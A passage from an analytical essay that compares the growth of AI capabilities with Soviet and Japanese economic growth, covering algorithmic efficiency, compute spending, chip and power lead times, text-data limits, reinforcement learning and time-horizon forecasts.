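Their result may not hold for the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot when its developer removes bad text, while a large one can absorb more material of mixed quality. Recipes may also matter in a way this experiment misses. Many design improvements let developers train much bigger models without training becoming unstable or running out of memory, which makes more compute usable even if the improvements save little of it in a small test.

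The difference between data and algorithms matters to forecasters because data is partly an input that developers have to keep buying. Leading developers spend billions of dollars on it, according to Epoch AI, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can gain only so much by selecting from it more carefully.

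### Compute outside the final training run

Accounts of AI progress usually count only the compute used to train the finished model. The effects of some of the developer's other compute therefore end up in the residual, just as Abramovitz's residual included the effects of research and education.

Distillation is the clearest case of an efficiency gain that depends on the compute used to train an earlier model. Developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, or on text the larger one has generated. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, the model it imitated, and took about 3% as much compute to train. It looks more than thirty times as efficient, but it could not have been trained this way without first training BERT.

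Models that reason at length before answering create a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Part of that gain requires extra compute every time the model answers. A developer can also make the switch only once, just as Singapore could move most of its children into secondary school only once, though the developer can keep improving how its models reason.

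Research also takes compute, because developers find better methods by training many trial models, and methods that work only at large scale are hard to discover with small trials. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use a model in which spending on compute also produces better algorithms. Because compute and the time horizon (the length of task that AI can complete) both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. Slower compute growth would therefore slow the whole trend, including the part that comes from better algorithms.

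That conclusion follows from their assumptions as much as from the data. Two quantities both grew steadily for six years, which could mean that one drove the other or that the two trends were separate. Their model also rules out rapid progress from software alone, though whether that is possible is one of the main questions in dispute. The model gives forecasters a reasonable pessimistic case, and the table of shares gives the optimistic one.

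### Spending, compute and output in the whole industry

In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) made growth accounts for the American AI industry as a whole. They estimated the amount of compute from data centres' electricity use and the efficiency of their chips, then valued it at chip rental prices. The value of compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. The physical amount grew faster, about 3.1-fold a year, because each dollar bought more computing as chips improved.

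To estimate real output, they adjusted for quality. They assumed that developers used half their compute to answer users and half for research and training. For answers, they tracked the lowest price of a model at each level of benchmark performance. The price per token fell about 97% a year, but models used about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year. The price of an answer of a given quality therefore fell about 94% a year, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much as the year before. For training, they used the roughly threefold yearly efficiency gain from the 2024 estimate.

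By this calculation, quality-adjusted output grew almost 24-fold a year. In logs, physical compute accounted for about 36% of this growth and the quality adjustments for the rest. This is only limited support for a large residual, because half of the calculation takes its efficiency growth from the 2024 paper and so cannot confirm that paper's estimate. The other half depends on prices, which may also fall because sellers compete harder. Korinek and McKelvey assume that profit margins stayed about the same, and they warn that benchmark performance may be a poor guide to economic value.

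Almost none of this growth shows up in GDP, because prices fell nearly as fast as output rose and most AI output is used to make other goods and services. If all the quality gains had passed into final goods and services, they would have added about 4 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2025, which Korinek and McKelvey give as an upper limit.

### Anthropic's training runs in 2026

All these estimates need figures for training compute, which leading developers rarely publish. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). He reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable available,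 and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A commenter replied that "most" still allows the largest Claude models to have used more. Even so, the training runs were smaller than many people had expected. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from early 2025 in which Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten models from all developers would be above 10^26 by 2026.

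If public estimates exaggerated the growth of compute as well as its level, they also made the residual look too small. The sixfold estimate implies that effective compute at the frontier grew about 27-fold a year. If physical compute grew only threefold instead of 4.5-fold, efficiency must have grown ninefold, and compute's share falls from 46% to 33%. This calculation holds because m was estimated from Llama models, whose training compute Meta had published.

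Kaplan gave no percentages, and his statement concerns one company. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the small training runs, because a company can keep its final runs below 10^26 operations and still use a fast-growing amount of compute on experiments, synthetic text and trial models. In that case, some of what Anthropic counts as algorithmic progress comes from that compute.

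### Comparison with the Soviet accounts

Inputs accounted for about 70% of Soviet growth in the 1950s and 1960s. Compute accounted for a similar share of the growth in effective compute on the 2024 estimate, about 60%, but less than half on the sixfold estimate. However, the share at one moment is a poor guide to later growth. Inputs also accounted for about 68% of Hong Kong's growth from 1966 to 1990, and Hong Kong became rich. The Soviet Union differed because its TFP stopped growing after 1970, even as it kept adding capital.

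AI has so far shown nearly the opposite pattern. Newer efficiency estimates are higher than older ones, though partly because they include later stages of training and use benchmarks instead of loss. Anthropic's models kept improving in 2026 even though most of its training runs were modest. This evidence doesn't fit well with Frey's warning that developers are only scaling up a known method, as Soviet planners did with steel mills.

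The comparison still partly holds, because the AI residual seems to depend on growing inputs. A Soviet factory that adopted a better process would have kept the benefit even if the state had stopped building factories. By contrast, some AI methods deliver their full benefit only in larger training runs, and developers need compute to find new methods and money to buy better data. If compute growth slowed sharply, efficiency would probably keep improving, but more slowly than in the years researchers used to estimate its rate of improvement.

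## How long the inputs to AI can keep growing

Soviet growth slowed once inputs grew more slowly and each addition to capital yielded less. Either change could slow AI too. But the scaling law already includes the diminishing returns that people usually cite against AI scaling, so they were present throughout the years of fast progress.

With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, which matches an estimate OpenAI researchers published in 2020, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss (the part above the floor) by 11%. Halving it takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord turns the formula round. If accuracy is one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, and computer scientists seldom meet powers above three in problems they consider tractable. He adds that better algorithms make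 each step cheaper without making the curve less steep. (The comparison of LSTMs and Transformers suggests that a rare invention does change the slope.)

The same law predicts steady progress as long as compute grows steadily. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the reducible loss falls about 7% every year. Progress would therefore slow only if compute grew more slowly or returns fell below the fitted law. Weitzman thought Soviet industry had the equivalent of the second problem, because extra machines added less and less output when workers were scarce.

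The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that returns have always diminished, and that the phrase is informative only when results are worse than the known power laws predict. Gwern had argued the same in November 2024, in comments on Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, after the economist Scott Sumner cited a news report that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had disappointed its makers. Gwern replied that developers had already used the power laws to plan their models, so the report mattered only if something had gone wrong beyond the diminishing returns they expected, and it gave no details of what that was. Training might have failed. The loss might have fallen less than predicted, or fallen as predicted without improving test scores. Or the model might have had only ten times GPT-4's compute, when earlier generations had brought a hundredfold increase.

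In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, Storm (2025), an economist at Delft University of Technology, argues that the returns to scaling are already too poor to justify the strategy. He says language models match patterns in text and lack a sound model of the world, so beyond some point more data and chips cannot fundamentally improve them. He describes a developer spending $50 million and three months of chip time for a 0.3% gain on some measure. He doesn't compare that gain with what a scaling law would predict, so the example can't show that returns have worsened.

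Evidence from the year after Storm's paper weakened this part of his case. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and Ord suspects that the apparent acceleration comes from how it was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that. Even if the acceleration is exaggerated, these figures are hard to reconcile with a wall in 2025. Storm's arguments about money, electricity and construction are stronger, and they don't depend on the wall.

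### Spending

Spending on compute in the American AI industry grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, by Korinek and McKelvey's estimate. That is a rise of 140% a year. Suppose it started at 1% of GDP and GDP grew 5% a year in current dollars. The formula for the crossing time gives

T = ln(100) / (ln 2.4 − ln 1.05) ≈ 5.6 years

until spending on compute equals the whole of GDP. It would reach a tenth of GDP in 2.8 years. Starting from 0.1% instead of 1% would buy only another 2.8 years. Spending growth has to slow soon, however good the models are, though the arithmetic doesn't say at what share of GDP. Krugman thought an investment share of 40% was close to a limit, and China went past it.

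*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, tracks the cost of the largest system for training a single model. That cost was $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and the post projected $22 billion to $28 billion for 2026. At the same pace, it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which the post describes as borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. According to the post, developers could pay the 2030 figure only if AI had become a transformative commercial success.

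The compute of these systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year. Chips delivered 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and higher spending accounted for the rest. If spending stops growing, compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, which cuts the logarithmic growth rate by nearly three-quarters. The post projects a 2,000-fold increase in compute between 2022 and 2028. At the slower pace, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

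Commenters on the post thought this somewhat too pessimistic. Chip makers earn very high margins, which could shrink once demand stops growing so fast. Removing those margins entirely would save about three years. One commenter expected compute to grow 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown, which would shorten the 22 years to 17. Better algorithms would also continue to help. If algorithmic efficiency kept growing sixfold a year, effective compute would grow about 8-fold a year instead of 21-fold. That is a 30% fall in the logarithmic growth rate, a much milder slowdown than the Soviet Union's.

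AI developers also have to replace their capital much sooner than Soviet planners did. A steel mill could remain part of the Soviet capital stock for decades, but Storm puts the useful life of servers and related equipment at three to five years, and says that AI chips may be obsolete in two or three. Suppose chips last four years and a developer's spending on them levels off after growing 2.4-fold a year. Its stock of chips, valued at cost, still grows about 2.4-fold in total over the next three years, as purchases at the new level replace the smaller early ones. The stock then stops growing, because each year's purchase only replaces the chips being retired.

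Whether developers can keep raising their spending depends on revenue, which the scaling law does not predict. Ord points out that customers may pay far more for a slightly better model, so the financial return on compute could be good even while the technical return is poor. At the extreme, a system able to do half the world's work would earn back the cost of almost any training run. Storm, by contrast, thinks revenue cannot justify the more than $5 trillion that companies planned to invest over five years, and that they will have to borrow on a dangerous scale. Large technology companies issued $75 billion of investment-grade bonds for AI in September and October 2025 alone, compared with an average of $32 billion a year over the previous decade. They had quickly come to depend on lenders, though they may still be able to repay them.

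### Lead times, chips and power

Even a developer with unlimited money has to wait for buildings, chips and electricity. Epoch AI argues in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that the wait gets longer as developers spend more. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the time from planning to use.

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
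|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times matter because investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase at once. They prefer to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models earn and then decide about the next one. If each tenfold increase adds about a year of lead time, investors have to wait longer for evidence before each decision. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth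 around 2030. The accumulating delays would push the date to about 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

This forecast is about a company's whole stock of compute. Epoch AI expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because developers could move compute to them from other uses. It also allows that each tenfold increase might add only four months. A determined builder can beat the usual schedule by a lot. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one or two years.

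According to Storm's figures from late 2025, three manufacturers make more than 75% of the world's gas turbines, which many data centres use to generate their own electricity. Mitsubishi was telling customers that a turbine ordered then would arrive in 2030, and GE Vernova's deliveries had slipped past 2029. The manufacturers were slow to expand because a new turbine factory takes two or three decades to pay for itself, and they doubted the boom would last that long.

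The price of a gas-fired plant roughly tripled after 2022, to between $2,200 and $2,500 per kilowatt. The increase adds as much as $1.8 billion to the cost of a gigawatt of power. But the computing equipment for a gigawatt costs around $20 billion, judging from 2025 estimates for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, so AI developers can easily pay the higher price and are limited more by how soon a plant can be delivered.

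Storm also estimates that 100 gigawatts of data centres would need 420,000 construction workers, scaling up from the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site, which employs 5,000. This assumes that all the sites are built at once. If each took two years and crews moved from one to the next over five years, about 170,000 workers would be enough, though that is still a large number of electricians and ironworkers to recruit.

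Storm cites a McKinsey forecast that American data centres will use 606 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 224 in 2025, which is growth of 22% a year. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that physical compute had been growing 3.1-fold a year. For both rates to hold, chips would have to do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of energy each year as the year before, or AI would have to displace other work in data centres.

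Taking inputs from other uses can sustain AI's growth only for a while. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* splits the growth of the largest training runs into three annual increases: chips improve 1.35-fold, production of AI chips grows 1.65-fold, and the share of those chips used by the largest run grows 1.5-fold. That share can't exceed 100%. Production had also grown quickly because AI chips took up only 5% to 10% of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, and could expand into the rest. Once these two one-time sources of growth run out, making more AI chips will require more factories.

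### Text data

Developers could also run short of text. The Chinchilla researchers found that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small fraction of the parameters for any one token. This saves compute but needs more text. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a model using one in 32 of its parameters for each token should train on about 240 tokens per parameter in use.

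Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so setting D to 240 × N gives the amount of text needed for any amount of compute. A run of 4 × 10^27 operations, which the post described as possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens, and a run of 5 × 10^28 operations in 2028 would need 1,400 trillion. Common Crawl, the archive of web pages that most developers start from, held about 240 trillion tokens before filtering, and two models released in 2025 were trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion.

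In one experiment, showing a model the same text up to five times worked nearly as well as showing it five times as much new text, and up to 15 repetitions were still somewhat useful. Forty trillion tokens repeated five times make 200 trillion, half of what the 2026 run would need.

The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much a shortage of text would reduce the gains from extra compute. If text stops growing, the penalty for having too little of it stays fixed, and extra compute can reduce only the penalty for having too few parameters. The table compares the cut in reducible loss when text grows at the compute-optimal rate with the cut when it doesn't grow. The small exponents are both 0.1, which gives the overall exponent of 0.05. The large ones, 0.34 and 0.28, come from the Chinchilla paper.

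| Extra compute | Small exponents, text grows | Small exponents, text fixed | Large exponents, text grows | Large exponents, text fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11% | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 100 times | 21% | 18% | 51% | 36% |
| 1,000 times | 29% | 25% | 65% | 41% |

In both cases, returns gradually fall below the fitted law. Running out of text would resemble the Soviet shortage of workers, which made each new machine a little less useful than the last.

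Developers also have substitutes for web text. Gwern noted that training sets left out Twitter, most books and centuries of newspapers, even though people had been claiming since 2020 that models had already used all available text. Companies can license the omitted material, collect what users type, have models write or select text, or pay people to write. Paying people can't replace the web in bulk, because at Gwern's figure of $20 for a thousand good words, a trillion tokens would cost about $15 billion.

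Developers have so far also needed less text than the post expected, because they have trained with less compute. Kaplan put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26 operations. By the same formula, a run of that size needs at most 63 trillion tokens, or less than two passes through a 40-trillion-token collection.

### Reinforcement learning as a one-time increase

The growth of reinforcement learning from almost nothing to a large part of training is AI's clearest equivalent of Singapore's unrepeatable changes. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, training models to reason for a time gave gains comparable to those from bigger pretraining runs, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

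In October 2025 Ord argued that this bargain was nearly over. He compared two charts OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. He also thought that much of the benefit of RL came from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which the developer has to pay for with every answer.

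Such poor returns were acceptable while RL used little compute. The table shows how much total training compute grows if RL compute increases tenfold and pretraining compute stays the same.

| RL compute before the increase, as a share of pretraining | Total training compute is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 9.2 |

A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord concluded that inference was the main way left to scale compute.

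Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), agreed that spending more on inference often beats spending more on RL for tasks a model can do at all, but found the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, there were few data points, and the company had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little. In a separate study at much smaller scales, a better RL algorithm had more than twice the slope of a common one. Doubling the slope would cut the 10,000-fold figure to 100-fold, so the estimate is extremely sensitive to the choice of RL algorithm.

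The reply also disputed that inference costs would remain a burden. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold per year, though it warns that cheap models trained on the outputs of larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real work. This is a good answer to the worry that AI will stay expensive to use, but it is less useful for forecasting the frontier, because the cost of the newest capabilities has not yet had time to fall.

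Some researchers doubted that RL created new abilities. *Slowdown After 2028* described an experiment in which models trained with RL did better than the original models when given a few attempts at each problem, but worse when given many. That suggests RL had mostly made models more likely to give solutions they could already find. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a related view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing that the field's techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining.

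Later models show that RL can still produce large gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to RL. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. Microsoft AI's June 2026 report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model (Microsoft AI, 2026) described log-linear gains over many thousands of RL steps, with each tenfold increase in training adding about the same amount. The post's worry that RL would stop working after a modest amount of training looks mistaken, but Ord also described log-linear gains, and each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much training as the last.

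If RL was a one-time increase, its effect should appear once for each developer, and there is some sign of this. The forum writer nostalgebraist observed in November 2026 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did the same only in late 2025. Neither company has sped up twice, so Anthropic's acceleration may be the same change arriving later, though the data are sparse and other explanations also fit the dates. The faster pace had lasted at both companies, so neither had yet used up whatever caused it.

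Pretraining started improving again in 2026, contrary to Ord's conclusion that little besides inference was left to scale. But that improvement may include a one-time gain. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI released improvements it had accumulated and then applied compute it had not been able to use before. Extending the new slope of 0.156 a year would repeat the mistake of extrapolating from a recovery.

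### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

If compute growth slows, the effect on capability depends on how much algorithmic progress slows with it. Whitfill and colleagues worked this out for the time horizon, the length of task that models can complete. They started from the observation that from 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

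Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. E is the compute developers use for experiments. The second equation gives the rate at which efficiency improves. In it, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas are to find as methods improve.

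Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiments outpace efficiency, this ratio rises and efficiency speeds up. If they fall behind, it slows down. It settles where the ratio is constant, which requires

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

The first equation gives the growth of the time horizon as s × (growth of C + growth of A), where s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, then

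growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Since the time horizon and compute both grew steadily, s must have been constant over those years. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. If s is 0.454, as they estimate, and λ/β is 0.95, another estimate, doubling compute multiplies the time horizon by about 1.85, including the effect of the better algorithms that the compute makes possible.

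Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family share their methods but differ in compute. A straight line in logs fitted well across about four orders of magnitude, though it flattened at the top. Most of the flattening could be because Meta trained its larger models on the same text as the smaller ones. The researchers don't regard two families as decisive.

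One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend suggests. An 80% success rate on those tasks would come seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. For example, if growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would slip by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 would slip by four.

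The delays also grow if s falls as compute rises, which the flattening suggests may happen. In that version of the forecast, models reach a one-week 50% time horizon seven years late, compared with two years late in the main forecast.

In the model, experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a burst of progress from AI systems doing AI research, because any number of automated researchers would add nothing without more chips. An appendix adds researchers as a second input, and halving compute growth then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the appendix counts only human staff, whose number at OpenAI had been growing 1.6-fold a year.

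The model also assumes that algorithmic progress responds to compute within months. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed that if developers stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, because they would learn to use what they had more effectively. In that case, a slowdown in compute around 2029 would not be obvious in AI models until 2031 or 2032.

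The steady trend behind the calculation has since become doubtful. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Anthropic's modest training runs don't refute Whitfill and colleagues' model, which counts experiments as well as training. But if reinforcement learning raised capability faster than total compute grew, the period used to estimate the relationship includes part of a one-time gain, and progress after a compute slowdown could be even slower than they projected.

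## Copying the leader: Japan's slowdown and models trained on human work

Unlike the Soviet boom, Japan's also involved rapid gains in efficiency. Jorgenson, Nomura and Samuels (2015), in *A Half Century of Trans-Pacific Competition*, calculate that Japanese GDP grew more than 10% a year from 1955 to 1970. Total factor productivity (TFP) contributed about 40% of that growth, or more than 4 percentage points a year, compared with about 1.5 in the Soviet Union over much the same period. Japan's TFP rose from 45% of the American level in 1955 to 93% in 1991.

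By Krugman's figures, Japan's growth fell from 8.9% a year in 1963–73 to 3.7% in 1973–92. Japan had gained much of its efficiency by adopting methods that other countries already used, and fewer of these remained as it got closer to the leader. AI models learn largely from human writing, so their progress might slow for a similar reason once they have learned most of what people can teach them.

### Why catching up slows growth

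Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, proposed that a country's efficiency grows faster the further it is behind the best methods available. In a simple form, their idea is

growth of T = g + c × ln(T\*/T)

where T is the follower's TFP and T\* is the leader's. The follower's own discoveries supply growth of g, and c measures how quickly it adopts what the leader already knows. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, use T\*/T − 1 instead of the logarithm, which makes little difference when the gap is small.

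If the follower discovers new methods as fast as the leader does, g equals the leader's growth rate, and the second term is the follower's yearly gain on the leader. With c at 0.05, a follower gains 3.0 percentage points a year when it is at 55% of the leader's level, but only 0.9 at 83%. Japan's output per person was at 55% of the leader's in 1973 and 83% in 1992, although output per person is only a rough guide to efficiency.

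A follower that discovers less than the leader never fully catches up. If the leader's efficiency grows 1% a year and the follower discovers nothing, then with c still at 0.05, the follower settles at 82% of the leader's level. At that level, copying alone raises the follower's efficiency by 1% a year, the same rate as the leader's.

Copying also takes skill. Benhabib and Spiegel assumed that schooling raises both g and c, and tested this on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. The version of the equation in which countries very far behind also copy slowly fit the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to match American TFP growth. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. *Mapping The Two Faces Of R&D* (Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen, 2000) argues that research helps with copying too, because a firm that does its own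 research can learn more easily from advances elsewhere.

### How well the equation fits Japan

The figures from Jorgenson and colleagues allow a rough test. If both countries discover new methods equally fast, the logarithm of the gap shrinks by a constant proportion each year. The narrowing from 1955 to 1991 then implies a c of about 0.066, at which Japan's TFP growth would have exceeded America's by 2.2 percentage points a year in 1963–73 and 0.9 in 1973–92.

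That is a fall of 1.3 points. Better methods also attract investment, so output growth should fall by more than that. Dividing by a labour weight of 0.62, as in the earlier calculation for Hong Kong and Taiwan, gives about 2.2 points. Japan's GDP growth fell by 5.2 points, so the shrinking gap explains perhaps two-fifths of the slowdown. The equation allows for some further slowing because American growth also weakened after 1973.

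The timing fits less well. Hayashi, in *Japan’s Lost Decade*, splits the growth of output per person aged 20 to 69 into four parts. In the notation of the first section, the formula is

Y/N = T^(1/(1−s)) × (K/Y)^(s/(1−s)) × h × E/N

where N is the number of people in that age group, E is the number employed and h is hours per worker. The exponent on T credits efficiency with the investment that it attracts. Capital gets separate credit only when it grows faster than output. The table shows each part's contribution in percent per year.

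| | Output per person aged 20–69 | Efficiency | Capital relative to output | Hours per worker | Share employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–73 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 2.3 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| 1973–83 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| 1983–91 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1991–2000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

The equation implies a smooth decline in efficiency growth, but Japan's collapsed after the 1973 oil shock, recovered in the 1980s and then almost stopped. A forecaster using the equation in 1973 would have correctly predicted Japan's slowdown but missed both the collapse and the recovery.

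Hayashi's slides suggest another reason efficiency growth could not last. They plot Japan's TFP against the share of its workers in farming, which fell steeply after the war. A worker who leaves a small farm for a factory usually produces more, so measured TFP rises even if neither workplace has improved. Each worker can make that move only once, so this is a one-time gain, like Singapore's increase in schooling, though growth accountants record it as efficiency.

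### Productivity, banks and ageing after 1991

The equation fails after 1991. If Japan had kept closing the gap at the earlier rate, its TFP would have reached about 98% of the American level by 2012. Instead, Japanese TFP fell by 0.05% a year while American TFP grew 0.53%, and the ratio dropped back to 83%. Jorgenson and colleagues see the most room for improvement in industries sheltered from foreign competition.

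Hayashi and Prescott (2002), in *The 1990s in Japan*, blame Japan's stagnation on low growth in total factor productivity (TFP). They reject the idea that firms could not get loans, because both large and small companies found money to invest. Shorter hours also played a part, as a change in labour law helped cut the average working week from about 44 hours to 40 between 1988 and 1993. A shorter week lowers the level of output once, whereas slower TFP growth reduces output growth for as long as it lasts.

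When Hayashi and Prescott put the actual TFP figures into a standard growth model, it reproduced the stagnation well. But the model takes TFP as given, so it cannot explain why TFP stopped growing. Some economists suspected that weak demand was the real cause. In a recession, firms leave machines idle and keep workers they don't need, which lowers measured productivity even though the firms' know-how hasn't declined.

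The banking crisis is another explanation for Japan's slowdown. Share prices fell about 60% within three years of their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the ten years after 1992. The Cato Institute cites an official estimate from late 1997 that put problem loans at 15% of GDP. Writers who expected Japan to dominate the world economy had praised its banks for lending without demanding quick profits. After the crash, many banks kept lending to firms that could not repay, because admitting the losses would have pushed the banks' own capital below the legal minimum.

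Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2008), in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*, looked for these firms by comparing the interest each company paid with the least an excellent borrower would have paid. A company that paid less was probably receiving a subsidy. By the early 2000s, about 30% of listed firms in the industries they studied paid less than this minimum, and those firms held about 15% of the assets. These "zombies" kept workers and customers who would otherwise have gone to better firms. In industries with more zombies, healthy firms invested less and hired fewer people.

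This is compatible with Hayashi and Prescott's finding that firms could borrow. A healthy company might have had access to loans but little reason to expand, because zombie firms were holding prices down and wages up. Bad lending could therefore have reduced productivity without causing a general credit shortage.

Much of the remaining gap in growth came from ageing. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2023) compares growth from 1991 to 2019, in percent per year.

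| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.83 | 2.58 |
| People aged 15–64 | −0.54 | 0.91 |
| GDP per person aged 15–64 | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| GDP per hour worked | 1.26 | 1.53 |

The difference in working-age population growth accounts for more than four-fifths of the difference in GDP growth. From 1998 to 2019, Japan's output per working-age adult grew slightly more than America's, by 31.9% compared with 29.5%. The decline in the working-age population was unusually easy to forecast because most people who would be of working age in 2000 had already been born when Kahn wrote his book.

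Even so, Japan was no longer catching up. Betts, an economist at the University of Southern California, ranked the twenty richest OECD countries by output per working-age person. Japan was 16th in 1990 and 17th in 2018. A country ranked that low should still have had a good deal to copy. But productivity growth also weakened elsewhere. *The Causes of Japan’s Economic Slowdown* (2021) found that the United States, Britain and France had a sharper TFP slowdown than Japan between 2005 and 2015.

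### Ord's argument about models trained on text

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares AI to a country catching up economically. He argues that language models get most of their breadth from predicting human text, which shows them techniques that people have already worked out. Copying these techniques is easier than discovering new ones, but as a model reaches the top of the human range, it runs out of better techniques to copy. Ord therefore expects at least a slowdown near that point, though he accepts that models can surpass people at some tasks.

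In the equation, humanity is the leader and the model is the follower. Human ability hardly changes over a few years, so a model that only copies would improve ever more slowly as it approached that level. To move past it quickly, the model needs a large g from its own discoveries. Japan eventually needed this too, but the leader it was copying kept improving.

Pretraining relies mostly on human text, as Ord says, but a model trained this way can learn more than any single writer knew. It can combine methods from fields whose experts never meet, much as a country can adopt the best practice in each industry from a different place. Some text also records facts that its author learned from the world. To predict the measurements in a laboratory report, a model has to predict the experiment's result, which the author may not have been able to do beforehand. Human ability is therefore not a strict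 limit on what a model can learn from text, although progress beyond it could still be slow.

### Learning from results

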